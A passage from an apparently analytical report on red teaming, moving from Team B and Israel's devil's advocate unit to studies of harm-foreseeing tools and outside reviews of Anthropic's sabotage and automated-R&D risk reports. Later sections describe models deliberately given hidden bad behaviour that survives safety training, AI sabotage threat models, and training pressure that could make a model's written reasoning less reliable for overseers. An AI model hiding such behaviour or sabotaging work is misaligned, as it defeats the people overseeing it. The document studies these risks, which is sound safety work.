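| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The 1965 estimate depended on an explicit assumption that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles for "a satisfactory deterrent" and had no other purpose for them. A key assumptions check should have caught this. But the board that Colby later abolished reviewed estimates throughout these years and didn't prevent the error. Open dissent didn't help much either. The Air Force usually gave higher figures than the other agencies, but in 1964 it expected no more than 900 launchers by 1970.

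George H. W. Bush replaced Colby and agreed to the exercise in 1976. The analysts already working on that year's estimate became Team A, and three panels of outside experts examined the same secret information. The panels on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts and attracted little publicity. The name "Team B" now usually refers to the third panel, which studied Soviet strategic objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

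Pipes's panel accused the analysts of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. A passage in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) criticises the analysts for ignoring the possibility that Soviet leaders seriously believed they could fight and win such a war. The assumption was reasonable to challenge, but the panel had its own bias. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes its members as hardline, and a US arms control official complained that all of them had made a career of alarm about the Soviet Union. Team B also conceded in its report that twelve weeks "clearly was insufficient" and that the product had flaws.

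Many of the panel's specific claims were wrong. It described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. The panel lacked data on new ways of detecting submarines, and stressed that the probability of advanced Soviet research was greater than zero, a claim that almost no evidence could refute. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of Soviet policy, later concluded that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong. When the panel "corrected" specific points in the official estimates, it always described a larger threat.

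Pipes still defended the panel in 2003, saying that events had proved it right about Soviet nuclear strategy. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Soviet military doctrine did call for an offensive if war came, and hardly anyone disputed that. The other question was whether Soviet leaders were willing to start or risk a nuclear war, and much more evidence suggested that they wanted to avoid one almost no matter what. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that the panel failed to separate these questions. A red team at an AI company could make a similar mistake by showing that a model can do something dangerous and then writing as if the danger were likely.

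The panel was persuasive despite its mistakes. Its findings reached the press soon after the 1976 presidential election. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces the panel's influence on later US estimates of Soviet intentions, and the panel's arguments helped to justify the American arms build-up that followed. In *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, an article written ten years after the exercise, Pipes presented it as part of a change in American strategy. It is hard to say how much the panel contributed to that change, because an influential group of politicians and experts was making the same case at the time.

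Team B therefore changed official documents (level 3) and probably contributed to changes in policy (level 4). Few other exercises in this literature did as much. A company that judged red teams only by how often they changed decisions would have to call Team B a success.

Whether a persuasive critic does more good than harm depends on how well its success tracks the truth. Let r be the probability that the official view is right, s the chance that the critic overturns it when it is wrong, and f the chance that the critic overturns it when it is right. If correcting a wrong view is worth G and abandoning a right one costs H, the critic helps on average when

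(1 − r) × s × G > r × f × H.

If the official view is right 80% of the time and G equals H, a critic is worth having only if they are more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong view as a right one. If G is instead ten times H, they need only be more than 0.4 times as likely, so even a critic with poor judgement can be worth having.

For the invented symptom checker, a month's delay is minor compared with harming thousands of patients, so the company can reasonably listen to a red team that is often wrong. Cancelling a product that would have helped those patients would do much more harm than a delay, so the company should want better evidence before cancelling.

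In 2005 a US commission on intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons called for contrarian groups that agencies would license "to be troublesome". It said these groups should not just take a harder line, a flaw it saw in Team B. An AI red team has the same flaw if it always argues for more caution or always argues for a faster launch.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel did create the permanent critic that Colby had wanted. After the 1973 war, on the recommendation of an official inquiry, military intelligence (Aman) set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments, often called *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be true". The unit's head reports directly to the head of Aman, not to the head of the research department whose work the unit questions.

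By 2023 Israel's political and military leaders believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet and could not launch a major attack. On 7 October Hamas fighters invaded southern Israel, killed more than a thousand people and took over 200 hostages.

The head of the unit had challenged the leaders' belief four times, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report. The officer sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and spoke at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th and at a debate before the head of Aman on the 27th, ten days before the attack. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

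This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack, when anyone in that position would want to have given a warning. But the letter refers to dated notes with many recipients, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. Hanauer and Connell (2024) accept the account in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses.

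The warning correctly identified Hamas's aims but was vague about what the group would do. The published version gave no date and did not mention an invasion. According to an Israeli headline that Hanauer and Connell cite, the officer imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than what happened.

Other people had more specific evidence. Aman had captured Jericho Wall, a detailed Hamas plan for a large invasion. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, recognised that Hamas was practising the plan and warned senior intelligence officers. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". Border sentries reported people with maps examining the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. One senior commander threatened a sentry with a court martial for continuing to talk about "nonsense".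 The army's chief of staff has since honoured the officer from Unit 8200, according to Kempinski (2026) in *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*.

The published version of the unit head's argument does not include the captured plan or the drills. A case that combined a motive for an attack with evidence of rehearsals would have been much harder to dismiss. But Hanauer and Connell report that the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, too few to examine the assessments of every threat Israel faced.

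Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff could have convinced the leaders. They may be right, because the unit already had the access that red teams usually lack. Its notes went to the people in charge, and its head spoke in front of the head of Aman. No published account identifies a decision that changed because of the unit's work, so its only known effect is that it raised a new concern (level 1).

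Part of the reason is that the leaders had a stake in the assumption. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, points out that it came to a considerable extent from Israel's politicians, who had based their Palestinian strategy on it. Accepting the warning would have meant questioning that strategy as well as moving troops. Roll also notes that in 2023, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view. Such an ally might have helped but wouldn't have guaranteed success, since leaders also failed to heed a correct warning in 1973 from the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

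A unit whose job is to disagree also has trouble showing when it believes its own objections. In 2008, a head of one such unit said its contrary view had turned out to be correct in few cases. This is expected, because the main assessment should usually be right, but it gives busy leaders a reason to discount the next warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader puts the chance of a major attack this autumn at 2%. The unit would always write a warning if an attack were coming, but it would also write a warning half the time when none was. By Bayes' rule, its warning raises the leader's estimate only to about 4%. If the unit wrote such false warnings only 5% of the time, its warning would raise the estimate to 29%.

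The unit's head appears to have believed the September warning, but its readers knew that the unit existed to contradict them. In Nemeth's experiments, devil's advocates who openly agreed with their own arguments had the same disadvantage. An official critic could reduce it by giving a probability with each challenge, so that readers can tell a sincere warning from a routine challenge. Even an estimate of 4% would have justified a small step, such as asking analysts to compare the drills with the captured plan.

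Hanauer and Connell argue that training in structured techniques would have helped Aman's analysts resist conventional wisdom. This seems doubtful, since several junior analysts and sentries had reached the right conclusion without such training and their superiors had overruled them. Their suggestion of a war game based on the Jericho Wall plan is better, because it would have made the senior officers test the belief that the plan was beyond Hamas's ability.

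An agreed list of indicators might also have helped. Nobody ordered analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was putting the plan into action. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) describes newly released signs from the eve of the attack, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards, movements by rocket and anti-tank units, and the arrival of Hamas's military chief in an emergency shelter. The officers on duty could have checked these signs against such a list instead of debating what they meant in the middle of the night.

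Aides woke the army's chief of staff at 3:30 that morning, and he told Aman to review its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request for such a review from a senior leader. It came a few hours before the invasion. One battalion commander later said that even one hour's warning would have been enough to get fighters into position and put local security squads on alert.

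### Independence, access and timing

The three histories differ in what the critic had and what it lacked.

| | CIA proposal | Team B | Israeli unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | An opponent of the idea would choose when to use it | Outsiders, mostly of one opinion | Separate reporting line, tiny staff |
| Access | Written reports to the director | Director and presidential advisers | Senior military and political leaders |
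| Timing | Throughout the drafting of a paper | Twelve weeks during the annual estimate | 10 to 16 days before the attack |
| Was the critic right? | Never tested | Mostly wrong | Broadly right |
| Effect | None known | Level 3, probably level 4 | Level 1 |

Critics who are independent of managers can still lack an open mind. Team B was independent of the CIA, but its members largely agreed with one another before they began. An AI company that hires outside critics should therefore look at what they already believe and include people who expect different results from one another.

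Access helps only if the decision-maker is willing to reconsider. Israel's leaders received the warnings and rejected them, much as President Johnson's advisers took part in the Sigma games and carried on with the war. A company can test this willingness in advance by asking an executive to write down what evidence would persuade them to postpone a launch. If the executive can't think of any, a red team is probably a waste of money.

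Competition between whole organisations might work better than one small critic. The Israeli inquiry after 1973 also recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister and stronger analysis outside the military. Roll finds that most of the inquiry's recommendations had no lasting effect, partly because Aman resisted losing its dominant position. The small internal critic survived, which fits the CIA drafters' observation about the options managers prefer. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) finds groupthink and contempt for the enemy before both attacks, although Israel had studied the earlier failure for decades. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Aman is now trying to overcome its arrogance and flawed assumptions, partly by moving intelligence work closer to the troops.

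These cases are famous, and famous cases are mostly failures, because historians seldom write about a critic who quietly persuades an agency to correct an estimate. The other two panels of 1976 are much less well known than Team B but probably closer to ordinary good practice.

AI developers also have an advantage over intelligence agencies because they can run experiments to settle some disagreements. A developer can test its own model, or try a product on a few hundred users, and compare the results with what the red team and the project team predicted. Pipes's panel couldn't experiment on the Soviet leadership, and Aman couldn't rerun Hamas's preparations under controlled conditions. Such tests should make a mistaken red team easier to detect, at least on questions that a test can answer. A company could require its red team to name, for each major objection, a result that would show the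 objection to be wrong, and require the project team to do the same for its plan.

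## Studies of AI developers trying to foresee harm

Researchers have also tested structured aids, such as question sheets, stories and software, on people who build AI systems. People use these aids before or while they design a product. Some aids help people name more harms. Most of the studies can't show whether naming more harms changes a product, because participants assessed invented products or somebody else's.

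### More harms, of uncertain quality

Two earlier tools use language models to suggest harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes AHA! as a tool that generates examples of how a planned system could harm different groups of people. *Farsight* (2024) describes software for people who are still writing the prompt behind a new feature. The software compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows a warning symbol if many of them are similar. A language model then suggests possible uses, the people each use would affect and how it might harm them. Users can edit or delete these suggestions and add their own.

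The participants were 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. First, without help, they listed possible harms from an email summariser. Next they assessed a classifier for toxic text. Fourteen used the full software, 14 used a simpler version of it and 14 used a document of existing guidance. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

People who had used the full software listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first. The increase was 3.0 for those who had used the simpler version, while the group with written guidance showed almost no change. The benefit therefore continued after people stopped using the tool, at least within one session. At first, most participants started by looking for technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but later more of them started by considering who would use the feature and why. The designers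 of the invented symptom checker would need to do the same to notice that patients leave things out.

Seven raters, four of them authors of the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was without knowing which aid the participant had used. The scores did not change significantly, and *Farsight* concludes that the quality of the harms stayed the same. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Such noisy scores could easily hide a real improvement or decline.

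The paper also describes a hypothetical teacher who abandons a planned essay-feedback app after using the software. One real participant talked about rethinking whether a feature was worth developing. The researchers had assigned the features, so nobody had a product to abandon, and the study provides evidence only of new concerns (level 1).

### Stories for people who would rather skip the exercise

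People who volunteer for such a study may already care about harm. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach developers who don't. They first observed a technology organisation that had templates, training and a helpful governance team. Data scientists mostly ignored these, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

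The researchers then built a system that writes alarming stories about a developer's own project. It generates many stories, looks for unexpected victims and keeps the two most severe. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs delays maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

Twenty-nine practitioners looked for fairness problems in their own projects. Each did one task without stories, then another with either alarming stories or ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

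| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Alarming stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, first task → second task | 7.5 → 8.3 | 5.4 → 16.6 |
| Harms named, first task → second task | 1.46 → 1.31 | 1.31 → 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between tasks. Comparing the two kinds of story avoids that problem, and the alarming ones did better. But these measures are weak evidence of whether the harms were realistic. The system selects stories for severity, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that a detailed story can make an unlikely event seem probable.

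Some participants said what they would do next. One, for example, felt motivated to filter harmful comments out of a project's training data. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they had changed anything in their projects. This was the right question, but the answers were self-reported. The researchers claim only to have captured short-term engagement, not lasting changes in behaviour.

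### What a product needs and what a model can do

A team can also reject an idea because no realistic model would be good enough for it. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, and drew up seven three-by-three grids for spotting such ideas. The main grid compares the performance a product needs with the performance a model can be expected to reach. The others cover the severity of errors, unequal performance between groups, data quality, missing information, users' tolerance of errors, and how easily people can detect and correct them.

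A child welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how a team would get from a description to a verdict.

1. **Describe the prediction, the data and the use.** The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Hotline staff use the score when they decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment.
2. **Judge how well it must perform.** A false alarm could separate a family unjustly, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The tool needs excellent performance.
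3. **Judge how well it is likely to perform.** The records contain gaps, errors and the biases of earlier staff. They also say little about the child's immediate safety, which is what the staff have to judge. Excellent performance is unlikely.
4. **Compare the two.** The idea falls in the high-risk part of the grid, so the team should drop it or find a safer use for the prediction.

The county's Hello Baby programme is an example of a safer use. It makes a similar prediction from similar records, but uses it to offer voluntary support to parents of newborns. Moderate performance is enough for this purpose, because a false alarm leads to an offer the family doesn't need, and families the model misses can still use services that are open to everyone.

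A simple calculation shows why changing the use can matter more than improving the model. Suppose each correct output does an amount of good B and each error does an amount of harm H. A system with accuracy a does more good than harm when

a > H / (B + H).

If bad advice from the symptom checker does 49 times as much harm as good advice does good, the product needs an accuracy of 98%. In the earlier invented example, real patients got bad advice 9.4% of the time, an accuracy of only 90.6%. The company could instead use the model to help patients prepare questions for a doctor's appointment they already have. If an error then did only four times as much harm as a correct output did good, the threshold would fall to 80%, and the same model would pass.

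The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that the grids help developers apply it. Saxena and colleagues tried them on six existing systems, knowing how each had turned out. They consulted researchers, data scientists and designers, but did not test the grids with a team that was choosing a product, so the study doesn't show how much the grids help, if at all. Allegheny County did turn to a lower-risk idea, but it did so after the screening tool had drawn criticism, not because of the grids. A fair test would be to give teams old product proposals with the names and outcomes removed, and check whether the grids helped them tell the failures from the successes.

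### Choosing between ideas

Some of the same researchers tested a related exercise on practitioners. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) put 15 professionals with experience of AI products into four teams and gave them about 50 minutes to assess six ideas for a fictional education company. A card for each idea listed who would pay for it, who would use it, whom it would affect, what it would do and what data it needed. Participants first rated the ideas individually on 15 questions about possible harms and commercial matters such as revenue and running costs. Each team then compared its ratings and placed the ideas on a chart of risk against benefit.

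All four teams gave the same two ideas the worst rating: a system for grading teachers and cameras that look for signs of cheating in exams. They agreed quickly about risks but argued longer about benefits, often because the people who would benefit were not the ones who would bear the burdens. Participants also redesigned ideas without being asked. One proposed turning an automatic essay marker into a tool that shows teachers example essays for comparison.

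The agreement between teams is weak evidence that the exercise helped. The card for the teacher-grading system said that it would help school districts lay off underperforming teachers, and most people would see the danger in that without a chart. The study had no comparison group that discussed the ideas without the exercise. No company had intended to build any of these products, so rejecting an idea did not change a real decision (level 4). The study's best evidence is for redesign on paper (level 3).

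Another aid for this stage is a set of 24 cards that pair values with possible harms. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), 30 designers answered a survey about the cards and related materials, and 12 gave interviews. They found the toolkit clear and valuable, but these opinions don't show what they went on to build.

### Learning from other products' failures

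RiskLens, the newest of these tools, matches a planned product with past incidents. It draws on a collection of 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. In the original version, a language model classifies the product and every incident by eight features, such as technology, field of use and intended users. The software then scores each incident:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × text similarity + b).

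m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 otherwise. The β values are weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology has a weight of 1.18, and a shared way of interacting with users has a weight of 0.49. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with scenarios for the new product, ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency, and suggested safeguards.

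For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens picked a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method, which compared only the wording of the descriptions, picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge. The phishing case is plainly more useful to Selzy's developers. In 246 such comparisons, the language model GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens choice 86% of the time. However, Tang and colleagues had also trained the ranking on GPT-4o's judgements of relevance, so GPT-4o was likely to favour RiskLens's choices. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time, which is some reassurance, though this check was not independent.

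The user study had 21 participants, all graduate students or researchers. Each chose a product from the database or made one up, diagrammed a plan for assessing its risks, used RiskLens and could then revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including their confidence in the plan. One participant, who had started with technical risks, added ethical and governance risks. The study had no control group and no independent ratings of the plans, so participants might also have rated a second attempt higher without the software. The clearest effect is at level 1.

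A list of past incidents also favours harms that somebody noticed and reported. If a patient leaves out a symptom, gets bad advice and stays at home, the case is unlikely to become a news story. A team that relied on the list could miss the symptom checker's main fault.

### Whether a machine's first draft narrows the search

Help from a language model could backfire if people stop looking beyond its suggestions. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this happens when engineers review an AI system's first draft of a safety analysis. The engineers adopt the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking its contents, and doubt any danger it leaves out. Their managers also give them less time because they have seen how quickly the draft appeared.

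The argument rests on a mathematical model with illustrative values, and Siddique did not measure the effect. In the model, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the dangers and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews a draft, the chance of finding a danger that the AI missed falls to

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086.

The four reductions stand for the draft's categories, the time spent checking, self-doubt and the shorter schedule. Together, the AI and the engineer find

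0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68%

of the dangers, 17 percentage points less than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI for gaps, much as one might use a language model as a devil's advocate, the model gives 90%.

This comparison depends heavily on Siddique's calculation shortening the schedule only when the AI goes first. With no cut in either case, the figures are 70% when the AI goes first and 90% when the engineer does, so the order still matters a great deal. With the same 40% cut in both, the engineer-first figure drops to about 67%, and the order makes almost no difference in this model. An engineer without any AI would find only 51% under that cut, so even starting from an AI draft is better than using no AI.

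A better AI would also change the result. Siddique's formula implies that the draft does no damage if the AI can find about 84% of the dangers by itself. (The paper gives 74%, which doesn't follow from the formula.) A company can't easily check whether its AI is that good, because nobody has a complete list of a new product's dangers.

Some measured evidence supports the general worry. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Those tasks were not safety analyses, though, and Siddique calls for controlled studies with safety engineers.

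The user studies suggest that machine help can also widen the search for harms. The Google employees listed more harms on their own after using the software, and the alarming stories led developers to new categories of harm. These results don't refute Siddique, because participants had first practised listing harms without help, and they reacted to separate suggestions instead of having to approve a finished analysis. Machine help also doesn't always widen the search, since the ordinary machine-written stories added very little.

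A direct test would use a product whose failures are now known but unfamiliar to the participants. Half of the engineers would see an AI draft first, and the other half would write their own list of possible failures before seeing it. Both groups would have the same total time. The researchers would then count how many known failures each group found that the draft had missed. Until someone runs that test, a company loses little by having people write first. Klein's premortem already starts with two or three minutes of silent writing.

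### Whether any real product changed

| Study | What people assessed | Highest level with evidence | Did anyone drop, redesign or delay a real product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | Features that the researchers assigned | 1 | The study did not look |
| Nahar and colleagues | Their own projects | 1 | A survey asked after two months; the researchers claim no lasting effect |
| Saxena and colleagues | Six existing systems, assessed by the researchers | None | The study did not look |
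| Jung and colleagues | Ideas for a fictional company | 3, on paper | The study did not look |
| Tang and colleagues | Products from a database or made up on the spot | 1 | The study did not look |
| Siddique | Nothing, since this is a mathematical model | None | The study did not look |

An aid may persuade engineers without changing the decision about which products to make. Most of the professionals in the concept-selection workshops said they took no part in deciding which new products their organisation should make. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. A study that gives the aid only to engineers and designers will miss this obstacle, and the proposal for red teaming throughout a system's life does not resolve it.

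*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which outside assessors interview the people involved with a system, including its leaders and users, and compare the work with a list of good practices. The researchers applied it to a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They report that it identified problems specific to each system (level 1), and they want larger and longer studies to establish its practical value.

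A company could test these aids on its own early ideas in a randomised trial like the one proposed for premortems, provided the executives who control the budget take part in the reviews. Early ideas suit such a trial better than launches because a company considers many ideas for each product it builds and loses little by rejecting one.

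## When reviewers challenge an AI company's written risk argument

Most studies of tools for foreseeing harm used hypothetical products. Since 2025, reviewers have also challenged real risk reports, in which developers present their arguments and evidence about how dangerous their models are. The best-documented cases concern Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its reviewers accepted its conclusions but criticised its reasoning, and one of their questions exposed a factual mistake. The models were already on sale when the reviews appeared.

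### An argument on paper

A risk report suits red teaming because its main assumptions are already written down. A manager in a launch meeting can say that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous without giving evidence, whereas a risk report has to include evidence for the same claim. Reviewers can ask how the claim could be false and what would follow if it were, and anyone can compare two versions of the report to see whether those questions changed anything (level 3). But reviewers who start from the company's list of claims may never think about what is missing from it.

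Engineers in other industries call a similar document a "safety case". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that Anthropic chose a weaker name because "safety case" often implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have.

### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024. Other staff run the tests that determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and this team questions whether those tests and the company's commitments are good enough. The team's leader, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, calls it a "second line of defense" that looks for flaws in the work of the first. The company's policy at the time required internal feedback on each report about a model's abilities or safeguards. That feedback went to the chief executive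 and the officer responsible for the policy, who made the final decisions.

The team also deliberately creates models that misbehave in order to study them, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. If a safety argument would have led to one of these models being accepted as safe, the argument is flawed. In one study, the team gave models hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training didn't remove it.

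An internal team may still leave the company's core beliefs unchallenged. The result about safety training was bad news for anyone relying on that training alone, but Anthropic had already invested in other methods, such as studying a model's internal workings. The company would have found it harder to hear that those methods had serious limits, or that it couldn't safely hand over safety research to AI.

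Employees would probably find it hardest to question whether Anthropic should develop AI at all. The company's February 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that its AI development passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial work. The two outside reviews of its risk arguments that spring covered sabotage and automated research, but not this claim.

When the company writes the only risk argument, it chooses the framework, and its critics can only object to details. The red team could instead write its own case that the model is dangerous and have the company try to rebut it, as in a Team A/Team B exercise.

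### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic (2025) finished its first risk report in October 2025 as practice for the reports its policy would require for more capable models. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible".

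Writing the report exposed problems before any reviewer had seen it. Bowman, its lead author, says the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, mainly to learn who would notice if the model did something strange and whom they would tell. The team had planned to argue separately that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that it didn't intend to, and that the company would stop it in time. None of these arguments was strong enough alone, so the team listed nine ways a catastrophe could begin and defended a few dozen smaller claims. Bowman also mentions a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the nine arguments depended on it.

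The Alignment Stress-Testing team then checked the facts and wrote a critique. A second review came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and, according to Bowman, has no financial relationship with Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent a full draft on 20 August, including passages it would withhold from the public. METR replied with a list of assumptions it expected its judgement to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Because METR supplied the list for this key assumptions check, Anthropic couldn't limit it to assumptions that were easy to defend.

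Anthropic got one of the answers wrong, saying at first that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before answering. The company reads this reasoning to see what a model is doing, and such pressure could make it less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic blames the error on "internal miscommunications" that became clear only through METR's questions.

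Few effects of red teaming are as well documented as this one, because the reviewer and the company agree on the first answer, the correction and the question that prompted the correction. The episode also suggests that an outsider can find mistakes an internal team misses, since the internal team had access to the same information and apparently hadn't found this one.

The effect on Anthropic's later models is less certain. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, say the exercise led them to revise their threat models substantially and "supported changes" to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more reliable. In the report itself, Anthropic says working with METR "helped accelerate" some changes. Both phrases suggest the company might have made the changes anyway, but more slowly.

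An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 were no longer listed. METR still wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning the results that would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests had accurately shown the model's behaviour. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

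METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, and Anthropic put out a call for volunteers. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview wouldn't offer much protection against a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers.

Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so neither review could have affected its release (level 4). Anthropic's edits mostly described the situation more clearly, and it did not add safeguards in response.

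### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviews of the same document could show roughly how many problems remain. If one reviewer finds a problems, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, then

total number of problems ≈ a × b / c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal team finds 20 problems and outsiders find 23, with 10 found by both. The estimated total is 46. Together the reviewers have found 33, so about 13 remain undiscovered.

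The estimate is valid only if the reviewers work independently, and in 2025 they didn't. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began. This probably saved time, but a reviewer who has read the other reviewer's list is more likely to repeat what is on it. If the overlap in the example rose from 10 to 18 for that reason, the estimated total would fall to about 26 faults. The reviewers would have found 25 of them, so the report would seem to have almost no undiscovered faults. A company could avoid this by having the reviewers exchange lists only after both had finished.

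### Sixteen employees and a "very low" risk

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk arguments in early 2026. The first review, published on 12 March, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The second covered the section of the February *Risk Report* on AI that automates research and development. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or help AI systems with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models.

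METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning behind that rating. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. From their answers, the company concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, and took this as a sign that it couldn't automate other dangerous fields either.

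METR didn't call its review a key assumptions check, but its main objections fit the format.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Severity, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on the survey means "very unlikely" | It only meant a chance below 50% | Significant |
| Employees can judge what the model could do | People may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Questioning only those who gave worrying answers is harmless | They may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer | Minor |
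| AI research is an early sign of what will happen in other fields | AI may automate another dangerous field first | Significant |
| Only full automation is dangerous | Partial automation could also speed up research greatly | Significant |

Because of the first problem alone, the survey gives almost no support for a "very low" rating. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 30%, each would have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

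Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but in the opposite direction. A follow-up limited to worrying answers can't correct those errors, so it can reduce the number of worrying answers but never increase it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. The company could avoid the problem by questioning everyone, or a random sample that included people with reassuring answers.

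The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The table containing the main question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could anchor employees to a low estimate. The small number of respondents was another weakness. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, about 17% of the staff could still disagree, because a sample of that size would include no one from a minority that large about 5% of the time. METR considered both problems minor.

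By contrast, METR thinks the assumption about other fields is probably true, but it objects that Anthropic stated it without an argument. METR suggests comparing AI with human experts in several fields, or running trials that measure how much AI helps people in each. It lacked the expertise to settle the matter for fields such as biological weapons, so it marked as "uncertain" the claim that ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low.

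The last assumption in the table may matter most for later models. METR imagines AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction of the research. If AI does a share s of the researchers' work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, then

research speed = 1 / (1 − s) times the old speed.

If choosing the direction takes a tenth of the work, s is 90% and research could go ten times as fast. A shortage of computing power would reduce the speedup, but Anthropic could still truthfully say that its model had not fully automated research.

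### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low. But in a summary published on 8 May, METR (2026) says it would likely have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence to rely on. It agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

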